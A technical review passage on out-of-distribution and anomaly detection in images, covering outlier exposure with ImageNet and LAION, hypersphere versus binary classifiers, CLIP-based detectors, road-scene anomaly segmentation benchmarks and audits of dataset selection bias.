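Using Wang and colleagues' 15 million photographs as outliers worked worse than using no outliers, so size alone doesn't make an outlier set useful. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained detectors on smaller and smaller samples of outliers, down to a single photograph, and found that a few dozen could be enough to beat the best earlier methods.

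### The one-versus-rest test

For this test, researchers take an ordinary labelled dataset and treat one class, such as acorns, as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. They train the detector on acorn images and on outlier images that belong to none of the dataset's classes, so it never sees the classes it will have to flag. They repeat this with each class as the familiar one and average the AUROC.

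Ruff and colleagues ran the test on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with Tiny Images as the outliers, and on 30 ImageNet-1K classes, including ambulances, banjos and volcanoes. For the ImageNet-1K classes, they drew outliers from the full ImageNet collection after removing all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. Outlier Exposure usually relies on a classifier's confidence, but with only one familiar class there is nothing to classify, so the detector has to learn from the contrast between familiar images and outliers.

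### Half-spaces and balls

They compared two kinds of detector. In both, a network turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and a function l turns the features into a probability that the image is familiar. Both use the standard two-class loss, −log l(φ(x)) for a familiar image and −log[1 − l(φ(x))] for an outlier, and they differ only in l. An ordinary binary classifier uses l(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·z − b)), where training sets w and b. This cuts the feature space with a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side of it, however far away. Hypersphere classification uses l(z) = exp(−‖z‖²), which turns the loss into ‖φ(x)‖² for a familiar image and −log[1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)] for an outlier. The first term pulls familiar images towards the origin and the second pushes outliers away from it, so the detector accepts a ball around the origin. (In practice, Ruff and colleagues replace ‖z‖²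 with √(‖z‖² + 1) − 1, which grows more slowly for distant points.)

Suppose there are two features, with familiar images near (0, 0) and training outliers near (4, 0). A binary classifier might accept everything whose first feature is below 2, so it would confidently accept an unfamiliar image at (−10, 0). The hypersphere detector would give that image a probability of exp(−100), practically zero, of being familiar. The hypersphere detector should therefore be safer when the outliers don't surround the familiar images, but it can still fail if the network maps an unfamiliar image to a point inside the hypersphere.

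*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same danger with blood pressure. If all the known sick patients have high blood pressure, a patient with very low pressure is unusual among the healthy but even more unusual among the sick. The ratio of healthy to sick density is then large, so the ideal classifier labels the patient healthy. The paper's remedy is to add uniformly random points to the known anomalies. If a share s of the outlier class has the known density h(x) and the rest is uniform, the combined density is sh(x) + 1 − s. This never falls to zero, so anything rare enough among the familiar cases counts as unfamiliar.

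Lau and colleagues trained a binary classifier on computer network traffic with one kind of known attack. On denial-of-service attacks, which were new to it, its area under the precision-recall curve was 34.5%, below the 43.1% expected from guessing. Adding random points raised the figure to 79.3%. A hypersphere detector reached 89.9% without them, although it did worse than the binary classifier on another kind of attack. Across five datasets, random points helped the binary classifier on 19 of 24 unknown kinds of anomaly. Uniform noise worked badly as an outlier set for photographs, but Lau and colleagues add their random points to the features of a pretrained network, not to pixels.

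### Sixty-four photographs

On ordinary photographs, however, the shape of the region hardly mattered. With all the outliers available, Ruff and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 97.7% on the 30 ImageNet classes with the binary classifier and 97.3% with the hypersphere detector. The best earlier result was 85.7%, from a more elaborate method that also used outliers. That method trains a network to recognise how an image has been rotated or shifted, and takes it as a sign that the image is unfamiliar if the network does this poorly. On CIFAR-10, the binary classifier beat the earlier method by much less, 96.1% to 95.6%.

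The simple approach had performed poorly in earlier work. The paper that introduced the ImageNet version of the test reported 56.1% for a binary classifier with a loss that emphasises hard examples, while Ruff and colleagues got 97.5% with the same loss. They couldn't inspect the earlier code, but they suspect it didn't balance familiar images and outliers in each training batch.

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) then cut the number of outliers in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. With 64 random images from the full ImageNet collection, the binary classifier already beat the earlier best of 85.7%. A newer method that used no outliers soon reached 91.6%. Beating that took about 256 outliers, still a minute sample of a collection of 14 million. Random cropping, flipping and recolouring give the network many versions of each picture but don't add any new subjects.

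A single class of outliers could work well. Ruff and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for CIFAR-10. They found that a network trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that aren't cars, although the test contained no beavers. Adding more outlier classes improved the results.

### One photograph

Liznerski and colleagues also looked for the best and worst single outlier image for each familiar class. They used an evolutionary search that started with 64 random candidates. Over 50 rounds, it kept the better ones and replaced some with similar pictures. They judged each candidate by training a detector twice with that image as its only outlier, so each search took about 6,500 training runs. The table shows the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 and for ten of the 30 ImageNet classes.

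| Single outlier | CIFAR-10, hypersphere | CIFAR-10, binary | ImageNet, hypersphere | ImageNet, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 77.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Worst found | 43.3% | 31.6% | 39.2% | 26.3% |

The 79.3% is striking for one photograph, but that photograph was chosen by its score on the test images. A designer who doesn't know what unfamiliar images to expect couldn't choose this way, and a bad choice leaves the detector worse than guessing. For the hypersphere detector, the best single image worked about as well as 32 random ones.

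The worst outliers often had similar colours to the familiar images. This seems to conflict with Mukhoti and colleagues' finding that outliers close to the familiar images help most. Both results may be right, since a single similar image could teach a network to reject features that also appear in the familiar images, while with many such images it would learn which features differ.

### Why so few might be enough

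Ruff and colleagues suggest that a few outlier images can help so much because photographs contain information at many scales, from fine texture to the parts of objects to the layout of the whole scene. If they are right, each outlier image supplies many examples of unfamiliar features at once, so a detector learns far more from 64 images than it would from 64 rows of an ordinary data table.

To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers in the ImageNet test by increasing amounts, which removes the fine detail first. AUROC fell quickly even with slight blurring, and with enough blurring the hypersphere detector did better than the binary classifier. On handwritten digits, which have little structure at different scales, the hypersphere detector was better at every level of blurring and stayed accurate.

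The fall in AUROC fits the hypothesis, but it has another plausible cause. Ruff and colleagues blurred only the outliers, so a network could learn to separate the training images by sharpness alone. It would then accept the unfamiliar test images, which are all sharp. Training with noisy outliers fails for much the same reason.

Liznerski and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering every image, in training and in testing, and then searching again for the best single outlier. One filter kept only the coarsest information. On CIFAR-10, it kept just 16 of an image's 1,024 frequency components, enough to show broad patches of colour, yet the hypersphere detector's AUROC barely changed, from 77.7% to 77.5%. Keeping only fine detail lowered it to 68.8%. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 79.3% with unfiltered images, 77.2% with only coarse information and 75.0% with only fine detail.

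Both coarse and fine information can evidently help, as the hypothesis implies. But a single outlier was almost as useful without its fine detail, so the loss of that detail probably doesn't explain the whole effect of blurring. However, these experiments used one carefully chosen outlier, and the relative importance of coarse and fine information could differ with 64 random ones.

### No outlier photographs at all

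Liznerski and colleagues also built a detector that needs no training images for the task, using CLIP's ability to compare pictures with text. They give CLIP two descriptions, "a photo of a [class]" with the name of the familiar class filled in, and "a photo of something". If a is the image's similarity to the first description and b its similarity to the second, the suspicion score is

exp(100b) / [exp(100a) + exp(100b)].

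An image with similarities of 0.27 and 0.24 gets a score of about 0.05, so it counts as familiar. If the similarities were swapped, the score would be 0.95.

This method reached an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the ImageNet classes, better than any detector Liznerski and colleagues trained from scratch. It uses the phrase "a photo of something" to represent natural images in general, the role that the stand-in claim gives to ImageNet or LAION. However, CLIP had already learned from 400 million captioned images, which must have included many acorns and banjos. Liznerski and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar classes in the test may not be new to the model. They take some reassurance from an analysis by CLIP's developers, in which removing images that overlapped with the test sets hardly changed its accuracy on average. That analysis addresses duplicate pictures, but not other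 pictures of the same kinds of thing. On handwritten digits, the method's AUROC was only 59.0%.

### Where random photographs stop helping

The next table compares these detectors on harder tests, using all the available outliers. In the rows with 29 and nine familiar classes, Liznerski and colleagues reversed the usual test, leaving only one class unfamiliar. The column without outliers shows a basic method that uses only the first term of the hypersphere loss. The outliers came from Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and from the full ImageNet collection for the other tests.

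| Familiar images | No outliers | Hypersphere | Binary classifier | CLIP, no training | CLIP, trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class | 61.1% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 29 ImageNet classes | 49.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 64.8% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Nine CIFAR-10 classes | 52.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
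| One bird species | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| One texture | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Undamaged products | 64.0% | 70.1% | 66.1% | 56.4% | 76.2% |

The task is considerably harder when the familiar images are varied. With 29 familiar ImageNet classes instead of one, the binary classifier's AUROC fell by more than nine points, and the classifier needed more outliers to do well. In the CIFAR-10 version, deer were the hardest class to detect, at 77.0%, probably because the familiar classes included horses. In the ImageNet version, parking meters were the hardest, at 81.3%.

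Textures challenge the stand-in claim more directly. The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) has 47 classes of photographed surfaces with labels such as "cracked" and "braided", whereas ImageNet's categories are kinds of objects. Random ImageNet photographs raised AUROC to about 73%, and using more of them made little difference, so a shortage of outliers clearly wasn't the main difficulty. The familiar images may partly explain the weak result, because each texture has only 40 for training.

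MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured products and materials, tests whether a detector trained on undamaged examples can find defects. With ImageNet outliers, the binary classifier scored on average only two points more than the basic method without outliers, while specialised methods reach about 99%. ImageNet photographs don't show what these defects look like. Results varied widely across products and materials. For tiles, outliers raised AUROC from 63.7% to 95.5%, but for screws the binary classifier reached 62.0% and the hypersphere detector 41.9%.

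ImageNet outliers did about as poorly on industrial products in *RODEO*, which also retested Liznerski and colleagues' CLIP detector on medical images. The detector reached 82.4% on head scans and 72.5% on Covid-19 images, well below its results on everyday photographs. Its AUROC averaged 86.5% over 11 datasets but fell to 0.3% when the researchers made tiny changes to the images to mislead it, so a detector that scores well on ordinary test images may still fail under deliberate attack.

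For some tasks, no broad outlier set exists. *AP-OOD* gives the examples of translation from a less widely spoken language and recordings of faulty machines, where faults are too rare to provide a varied collection. Its text detector uses a hypersphere-type loss, with exp(−d²) as the probability that an input is familiar, where d is the distance from the familiar data. The method works with no outliers, a few or many. Researchers are thus still using the idea of a compact familiar region in 2026, mainly when outliers are few or unrepresentative.

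### What success with 64 images can prove

Sixty-four random photographs come from at most 64 of ImageNet's 21,841 categories, or about 0.3%. A detector trained with these outliers still flags most pictures from classes it has never seen, so it must have learned something that applies beyond the categories in its training images. This is good evidence that ImageNet can stand in for all natural images in the sense that it can teach a detector to flag unfamiliar ones.

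A sample that obviously lacks coverage can do well on the one-versus-rest test, so success on that test, including the 97.7% achieved with the whole collection, can't establish that an outlier set covers the visual world. Wider coverage may account for some of the improvement from 64 images to the full set, but more examples alone could have the same effect.

A theorem in *RODEO* appears to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the familiar images cluster tightly around the origin, and the real outliers cluster tightly around a point a fixed distance away in an unknown direction. If the training outliers all lie in one direction, the best boundary is a flat one halfway to them, which misses every real outlier on the opposite side. If the training outliers are spread evenly in all directions, the best boundary is a sphere around the origin, which catches the real outliers in any direction.

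Enclosing a region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat boundaries. If each outlier contributes one boundary, 64 outliers can surround the familiar images only if no more than 63 dimensions matter. The success of 64 photographs therefore suggests either that few dimensions matter or that the test is too easy because its unfamiliar images lie in much the same directions as the training outliers.

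There are good reasons to think this test is too easy. A single class such as acorns is very narrow, and most of the other 29 classes look nothing like it. Averaging can also hide a failure on one class. If AUROC is 99% against 28 of the unfamiliar classes and 62% against the last, the average is still 97.7%. Ruff and colleagues themselves say it may be time to move to harder tests, such as MVTec-AD.

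The one-versus-rest ImageNet test is stricter than many others in one respect, though, because its familiar and unfamiliar test images come from the same 1,000-class subset of ImageNet. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns, much as Lee and Kang do, that a detector can learn the differences between datasets instead of the differences in subject. In this test, a detector that had learned only to recognise the ImageNet subset would accept both familiar and unfamiliar images, and its AUROC would be close to 50%.

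Sixty-four images are enough partly because the test is easy, but that also makes the full collection's high score weaker evidence for the coverage claim. In the harder tests, varied familiar sets need more outliers. This could be because coverage matters or because a more complicated boundary takes more examples to learn. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the number of outliers fixed while changing how many kinds of thing they show. Adding more ImageNet photographs barely helps with textures and manufacturing defects, so the problem there is more likely what the photographs show than how many there are.

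## Tests on road scenes

Driving is a more favourable case than most applications for using ImageNet or LAION to stand in for all natural images, because pictures from a car's camera look much alike. But it is harder in one respect than tests that judge each photograph as a whole, because the detector must find something unfamiliar inside an otherwise familiar scene. If a deer is standing on the road, for example, the detector has to mark the deer's pixels and accept the tarmac around them.

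### Driving images against ImageNet

In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues trained a separate two-class model by retraining only the last layers of a network already trained to classify ImageNet. ImageNet's labels describe whole images, not individual pixels, so the team labelled every ImageNet pixel as unfamiliar and every pixel of the driving images as familiar.

Some of these labels are wrong, since ImageNet also contains familiar things, such as cars or the person holding the instrument in an image labelled "banjo". Bevandić and colleagues therefore repeated the driving images to balance the two sources. They estimate that cars appear in about 1% of ImageNet images but in almost every driving image, so the network should learn that car pixels are usually familiar.

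The density-ratio formula shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose a car fills half of its ImageNet picture, while cars cover 7% of a typical driving image. Car pixels then make up 0.5% of the outlier pixels and 7% of the familiar ones, a ratio of 14. If there are equal numbers of outlier and familiar pixels, the ideal detector gives a car pixel a 14/15 (93%) probability of being familiar. Without the repetition, ImageNet would outnumber the 18,000 training images of Vistas, a varied driving dataset, by about 71 to one. The probability would fall to 14/(14 + 71), or 16%, and a detector with its threshold at 50% would flag every car.

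But balancing doesn't change how the ideal detector ranks pixels, so it can't help much with familiar things that are also common in ImageNet. The detectors did score parts of some ordinary driving scenes as suspicious, probably because ImageNet has classes such as caravan, sports car and dome.

Bevandić and colleagues tested on WildDash, where only 15 of the 156 test images were negatives, meaning that every pixel in them counts as unfamiliar. Five of the 15 were altered driving scenes, which they argue can't be clearly distinguished from familiar scenes. The table gives average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, with and without these five. Random scores would give about 10% with them and 7% without.

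| Detector | Training images | Without altered scenes | All negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Cityscapes | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Softmax baseline | Cityscapes, WildDash validation | 17.6% | 19.3% |
| Labels both roads and rooms | Three driving sets, indoor scenes | 69.2% | 54.7% |
| Two-class | Cityscapes, ImageNet | 32.1% | 24.8% |
| Two-class | Vistas, ImageNet | 89.2% | 67.4% |
| Two-class | Cityscapes, WildDash validation, ImageNet | 96.2% | 71.4% |

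The softmax baseline does little better than guessing, because it mostly flags distant parts of the scene and borders between objects. The third row is close to a test of a narrow outlier set, because its model flags a pixel when an indoor label such as "bathtub" scores highest. That model did not flag the negative images that didn't show rooms, but the detectors trained with ImageNet did. This is good evidence that a broader outlier set helps, although the models also differ in design.

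The choice of familiar images mattered just as much, because a broad outlier set can't make up for a familiar set that is too narrow. When Cityscapes was the only familiar set, the two-class detector flagged every WildDash image and 94% of Vistas pixels. All Cityscapes images came from the same camera, so the network could separate them from ImageNet without learning what a road looks like. The detector trained with Vistas as the familiar set flagged only 0.01% of Cityscapes pixels.

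These results also rest on very few images. With ten negative images, misjudging one changes the detected share of unfamiliar pixels by about ten percentage points. The best detector was also trained on WildDash's own validation images, some of which show animals on the road, and it classified animals in the test images as familiar.

### Pasting outliers into familiar scenes

Negative WildDash images are entirely unfamiliar, but cars rarely encounter such scenes. For a more realistic test, Bevandić and colleagues pasted animals from another dataset into Vistas scenes. They also collected the eight Vistas images in which a real animal takes up at least 0.7% of the picture. The table again gives average precision.

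| Detector | Unfamiliar whole images | Pasted animals, 10% of image or more | Pasted animals, 1% or more | Real animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, Cityscapes | 10.1% | 28.8% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Two-class, whole images only | 89.2% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Two-class, with pasted patches | 68.6% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 25.6% |

The detector trained on whole images did worse than the softmax baseline on every kind of animal test. None of its training images contained both familiar and unfamiliar pixels, so it could reach perfect training accuracy by classifying the scene as a whole and giving every pixel the same label. For the last row, Bevandić and colleagues cut the main object out of ImageNet pictures along its bounding box (a rectangle around it), shrank it to 5% of the image and pasted it at a random place in a driving scene.

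Training with pasted patches helped greatly, but the detector may have learned to detect the pasting itself. To check, Bevandić and colleagues copied familiar objects from one part of a Vistas image to another. A detector that responded only to unfamiliar objects would not flag them. Average precision for the copied objects was 19.7% after training with pasted patches and 3.6% after training on whole images. Bevandić and colleagues accept that part of the success on pasted animals came from detecting the paste. The 25.6% on real animals is therefore more trustworthy than the result on pasted animals, though it comes from only eight images.

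Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, then merged the detector with the scene-labelling model, so that both used the same features. They tested three ways of using ImageNet on WildDash images with animals pasted in. Average precision was 2.9% with whole pictures and no pasting, 46.0% with whole pictures and pasting, and 46.8% with bounding boxes and pasting. Boxes remove most of the sky, road and vegetation in ImageNet backgrounds, so background contamination evidently did little harm to detection. It did harm ordinary scene labelling, where overlap with the correct regions rose from 43.7% to 47.2% when boxes replaced whole pictures. Only 544,546 ImageNet images have boxes, so less than half the collection worked as well as all of it.

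The 2019 detectors flagged things that ImageNet-1K has no class for, including toy-brick constructions, printed text, digital noise and the bonnet of the car carrying the camera. This supports the teaching reading, though some of these things surely appear in ImageNet pictures under other labels. The detector with its own two-class output also flagged every pixel in some overexposed or distorted driving images. It had evidently learned to treat an unusual appearance as a sign of unfamiliar content, which would be a problem when a car drives into low sun.

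### Patch size and small obstacles

The 2021 study by Bevandić and colleagues repeated the comparison with more careful averaging. When trained on whole outlier images, the combined model separated driving scenes from photographs of rooms and other places with an average precision of 98.9%, but it reached 3.5% on pasted animals, below the 5.0% of a softmax baseline trained without outliers. When trained with pasted patches, the model reached 34.9% on the animals, and a version that used Outlier Exposure's uniform target did about as well, at 33.8%. A detector that didn't share features with the scene-labelling model got 15.0%. Training a network to label familiar things thus seems to help it detect unfamiliar ones, even when it also trains on ImageNet.

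Bevandić and colleagues then randomly varied the patch size from 0.1% to 10% of the image. They used two benchmarks, *Fishyscapes* (2019) and StreetHazards. Fishyscapes has a Static set, made by overlaying objects on Cityscapes images, and a Lost & Found set of real road hazards recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. StreetHazards consists of computer-rendered driving scenes. In the next table, AP is average precision, and FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged.

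| Detector | Static AP | Static FPR95 | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | StreetHazards AP | StreetHazards FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 12.9% | 39.8% | 1.8% | 44.9% | 7.3% | 38.1% |
| Patches of one size | 82.9% | 5.1% | 15.7% | 76.9% | 18.6% | 79.1% |
| Patches of varied size | 86.2% | 2.4% | 21.2% | 36.9% | 19.7% | 56.2% |
| Varied patches and softmax | 84.0% | 10.3% | 30.9% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 30.9% |

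The detector does far better on Static than on the other two sets. Static's test images contain pasted objects, as the training images do, so the 86% probably overstates how well the detector would find a real object. On StreetHazards, training with ImageNet patches more than doubled average precision, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 38% to 56% when the detector is set to catch nearly everything.

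Most Lost & Found hazards are small, and the detector often misses them, partly because the network makes its predictions on a grid four times coarser than the image. An obstacle 20 pixels wide is only five grid points across. The softmax baseline does worse on large objects because it responds mainly to edges, which make up much of a small object but little of a large one. Multiplying the two suspicion scores, as in the last row, gives the best result on Lost & Found.

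On the Lost & Found validation images, varying the patch size cut FPR95 from 90.0% to 20.0%, although the patches came from the same ImageNet pictures. ImageNet already contained suitable objects, but it didn't show them as a driver would see them, small and on a road with familiar surroundings. Training data for a detector that judges pixels therefore has to cover the setting as well as the object. A larger web collection would contain more pictures of deer, but few would show them on a road from inside a car.

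### What later methods use as outliers

Most later methods still pasted outliers into road scenes but took them from a different source. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) introduced a method called PEBAL, which uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with a hand-drawn outline around each labelled object. PEBAL cuts objects out along these outlines and pastes them into Cityscapes scenes. Earlier work had trained on whole COCO pictures. The paper argues that this makes training unstable, because such pictures usually contain only unfamiliar pixels, and that it can also harm the labelling of ordinary scenes.

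COCO labels 80 kinds of object, far fewer than ImageNet. Its popularity suggests that researchers find clean outlines more useful than extra variety. LAION provides neither outlines nor boxes, so researchers would have to separate its objects automatically before pasting them.

Objects cut from other photographs and pasted into street scenes differ from their surroundings in lighting, sharpness and colour. *Anomaly Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style Aligned OoD Augmentation* (2023) calls this difference an obvious shortcut and makes the pasted objects look more like the scene around them.

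Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, concede that no outlier set can represent the whole visual world. They expect such a set to help if it is much more varied than the familiar images, but warn that it biases the detector towards things resembling the training outliers. Their method, UNO, tries to reduce this bias. It adds a class for outliers and scores suspicion as the probability of that class minus the highest probability of any familiar class. For example, if a strange machine gets 5% for the outlier class and at most 30% for any familiar class, while an ordinary car gets 8% and 90%, the outlier class alone would rank the car as more suspicious. UNO correctly ranks the machine higher, scoring it −0.25 and the car −0.82.

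Delić and colleagues also train a version on synthetic patches from a generative model trained alongside the classifier. Earlier synthetic patches seem to have been a poor substitute for photographs. *Residual Pattern Learning* (2023) reports scores on both tracks of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. On the anomaly track, average precision was 56.9% for NFlowJS, which uses synthetic patches, and 78.0% for DenseHybrid, which uses real ones. On the obstacle track, the two were almost level, at 85.6% and 87.1%. Real photographs may help more with the varied objects of the anomaly track than with small objects on the road, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

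Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) reject outlier sets altogether in *PixOOD*. They argue that using COCO objects as a proxy assumes what anomalies look like, which contradicts the idea of an anomaly. Their detector takes features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large general image collection, and reduces each small patch of the image to two numbers, the score of a known class and the distance to the nearest typical example of that class. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the familiar patches and compares it with a very wide one that represents everything else.

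This is also a density ratio, but it uses an invented background instead of an outlier set. A nearly uniform background fails on raw pixels, as the noise experiments showed, but it can work in two dimensions after a pretrained network has separated the patches.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

SegmentMeIfYouCan has become a standard test, partly because its organisers withhold the correct answers. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), it has 100 test images in the anomaly track and 327 in the obstacle track. In the anomaly track, things that Cityscapes has no class for can appear anywhere in the picture, while the obstacle track shows objects lying on the road. RoadAnomaly is an earlier set of 60 images.

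The table shows each method's average precision. Most of the figures come from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). The Lost & Found figures for PEBAL and OoDDINO come from *OoDDINO* (2025), which builds on the detector from *Residual Pattern Learning*.

| Method | Outliers in training | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | RoadAnomaly | Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | COCO objects | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.1% | 58.8% |
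| Maskomaly | None | 93.4% | not given | 80.8% | not given |
| PixOOD | None | 68.9% | 88.9% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| UNO | Real or synthetic, by version | 96.3% | 93.2% | 88.5% | 74.8% |
| OoDDINO | Yes, through the earlier detector | 85.6% | 94.5% | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| LARAD | COCO objects and two other sets | 96.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 77.8% |

No method is best on every benchmark. LARAD is best on the anomaly track, and PixOOD has the highest average precision on RoadAnomaly and Lost & Found without using any outliers. On the obstacle track, MultiShiftSeg has the best result in the comparison by Mu and colleagues, at 95.3%.

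Differences of a few points mean little, because published figures for the same method can differ. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists OoDDINO at 95.2% on RoadAnomaly, eight points above the figure in the table. Scores also depend on which pixels are evaluated. In *Residual Pattern Learning*, NFlowJS scores 39.4% on Lost & Found over the whole image and 69.4% when only road and pavement pixels count. PixOOD can also score pixels against the road class alone, which may explain some of the large differences between its results.

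Even the best detectors raise many false alarms. When LARAD catches 95% of unfamiliar pixels on the anomaly track, it also flags 2.5% of familiar ones. In an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, that is up to 23,000 pixels, enough to fill a square about 150 pixels wide. Mu and colleagues show it flagging a carriage and some distant mountains, which were unlike anything in its training scenes.

### Whether the best systems still need an outlier set

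The most direct test would replace one broad outlier set with another and change nothing else, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did with small images. The 2019 comparison came close, but both of its sets were versions of ImageNet. Mu and colleagues add sources one at a time and test on RoadAnomaly. Pasted COCO objects alone gave an average precision of 89.4%. Adding KITTI-AR, a set of realistic road anomalies, raised this to 92.1%, and adding their own Logic-6K raised it to 94.1%.

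Logic-6K contains no unfamiliar objects. Its makers took things that normally stand beside the road in Cityscapes, moved them onto the road, and had people remove implausible results such as floating objects. They argue that pasting COCO objects teaches a detector to detect unusual textures, so it misses a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane. A collection of all natural images wouldn't solve this problem, since the cone is familiar and only its position is wrong.

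The improvement supports the argument, but not conclusively. Each step also adds training images, and RoadAnomaly mainly tests new kinds of object rather than familiar ones in the wrong place. The obstacle track is a better test of objects on the road, and LARAD performs worse than several other methods there. Because every version includes COCO, the experiment can't show whether the moved objects would be enough without it.

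Comparing LARAD with PEBAL suggests that the outlier set is no longer the main constraint. Both PEBAL and the COCO-only version of LARAD learn from COCO objects pasted into driving scenes, but PEBAL reaches 45.1% average precision on RoadAnomaly and LARAD reaches 89.4%. LARAD uses a newer, larger pretrained network (DINOv2) and a different way of outlining objects. The 44.3-point improvement from those changes is roughly nine times the 4.8 points that the two extra sources added.

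Other recent gains have also come from pretrained models. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) aligned the image features of an existing detector with text and raised its average precision on Lost & Found from 46.0% to 69.5%. *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* describes a system that detects every object in the scene and then discards the familiar ones, so it relies heavily on a general object detector.

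A good system can do without an outlier set, though it may score lower. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached 92.8% on the anomaly track with no outliers and no retraining, close to Maskomaly's 93.4% and about four points below LARAD. *On Advantages of Mask Level Recognition for Outlier Aware Segmentation* (2023) found that adding outliers improved a detector that already worked without them.

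Pretraining alone isn't sufficient. In *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models*, a large pretrained network used without further training reached only 50.0% on RoadAnomaly, while another training-free method reached 85.6%. PixOOD and the 2026 road-aware method don't use an outlier set, but they still depend on broad image collections because PixOOD needs DINOv2's features and the road-aware method needs CLIP.

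## Audits of what ImageNet and LAION contain

The value of a broad image collection depends partly on which images it contains, whether researchers use it as an outlier set or to pretrain a network. Detection scores are only indirect evidence of a collection's contents, because they also depend on the training method and the test. Researchers can also audit the collections directly by comparing their images, counting what they show and looking for gaps.

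### How human selection narrowed ImageNet

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) built a second ImageNet from LAION-400M, selecting images by their captions alone, to see how human voters had affected the original's contents.

LAIONet is a set of LAION pictures selected by caption to match the classes of ImageNet-1K. About 21 million pictures had a caption containing one of a class's names. Because a word such as "crane" can refer to a bird or a machine, the caption also had to be close in meaning to the class's name and dictionary definition, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. The selection then excluded pictures that fitted several classes, pictures that LAION had tagged as not safe for work, and pictures in which the class name appeared as written text. This left 822,000 pictures in 915 of the 1,000 classes. LAION may still contain the other 85 classes,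 because the caption test was strict and a different text encoder yielded 938 classes.

Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's own validation pictures. Weighting each class by how often it occurs in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. The new pictures don't seem to be harder in general, since CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differed by only about two points. (CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet, as Shirali and Hardt acknowledge, because its text encoder helped to choose the pictures.)

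LAIONet and ImageNet differed mainly in how varied the pictures within each class were. Shirali and Hardt measured the similarity of CLIP features between pairs of pictures from the same class. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, and the ImageNet models did worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied.

Their explanation is a selection effect. Let X be the picture, T its caption and S the decision to include it. If S depends only on the caption, then

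p(X | T, S = 1) = p(X | T),

so among pictures with a given caption, selection doesn't favour any particular kind. ImageNet's annotators saw the picture, so this equation need not hold. Suppose half of the pictures captioned "deer" are clear close-ups and half show a deer partly hidden in a wood. If annotators accept 95% of the close-ups and 50% of the others, close-ups make up 66% of the final class. Choosing by caption would leave them at 50%.

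Shirali and Hardt support this explanation with three further comparisons:

- ImageNetV2, a later reconstruction of ImageNet's test set, has versions for which an average of 73%, 85% or 93% of annotators agreed that a picture belonged to its class. The version with the least agreement had the most varied pictures and was most like LAIONet.
- About a third of ImageNet's pictures have recovered Flickr captions. Some of these captions fit many other classes better than the class the picture is in, so the text alone probably didn't get the picture selected.
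- When Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for the captions closest to these recovered ones, the pictures they found were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

The evidence that annotators narrowed the range of pictures in ImageNet is good, but LAIONet isn't a neutral sample either. LAION's builders discarded every picture that CLIP scored as a poor match for its caption, so the pictures had already been selected partly by their content before Shirali and Hardt built LAIONet from them. This filter was probably more likely to remove pictures in which the named object is small or hidden, so pictures on the web may be more varied than those in LAIONet.

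A list of classes therefore overstates what an outlier set covers. ImageNet has thousands of pictures of animals, but people chose them because they show the animal clearly, while a driver may see only a deer's hindquarters between two parked cars. The same problem appeared in the road-scene experiments when the pasted patches varied in size.

### Telling the datasets apart

In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed a test, "Name That Dataset", of whether datasets represent the visual world. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 datasets a picture came from, and it did much better than chance. If all the datasets had been unbiased samples of the same visual world, no classifier could have done better than chance on new pictures.

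This is the same task as training a two-class detector with one broad collection as the familiar images and another as the outliers. If ImageNet and LAION were both samples of all natural images, the density ratio between them would be 1 for every picture, and the ideal detector would always output 50%.

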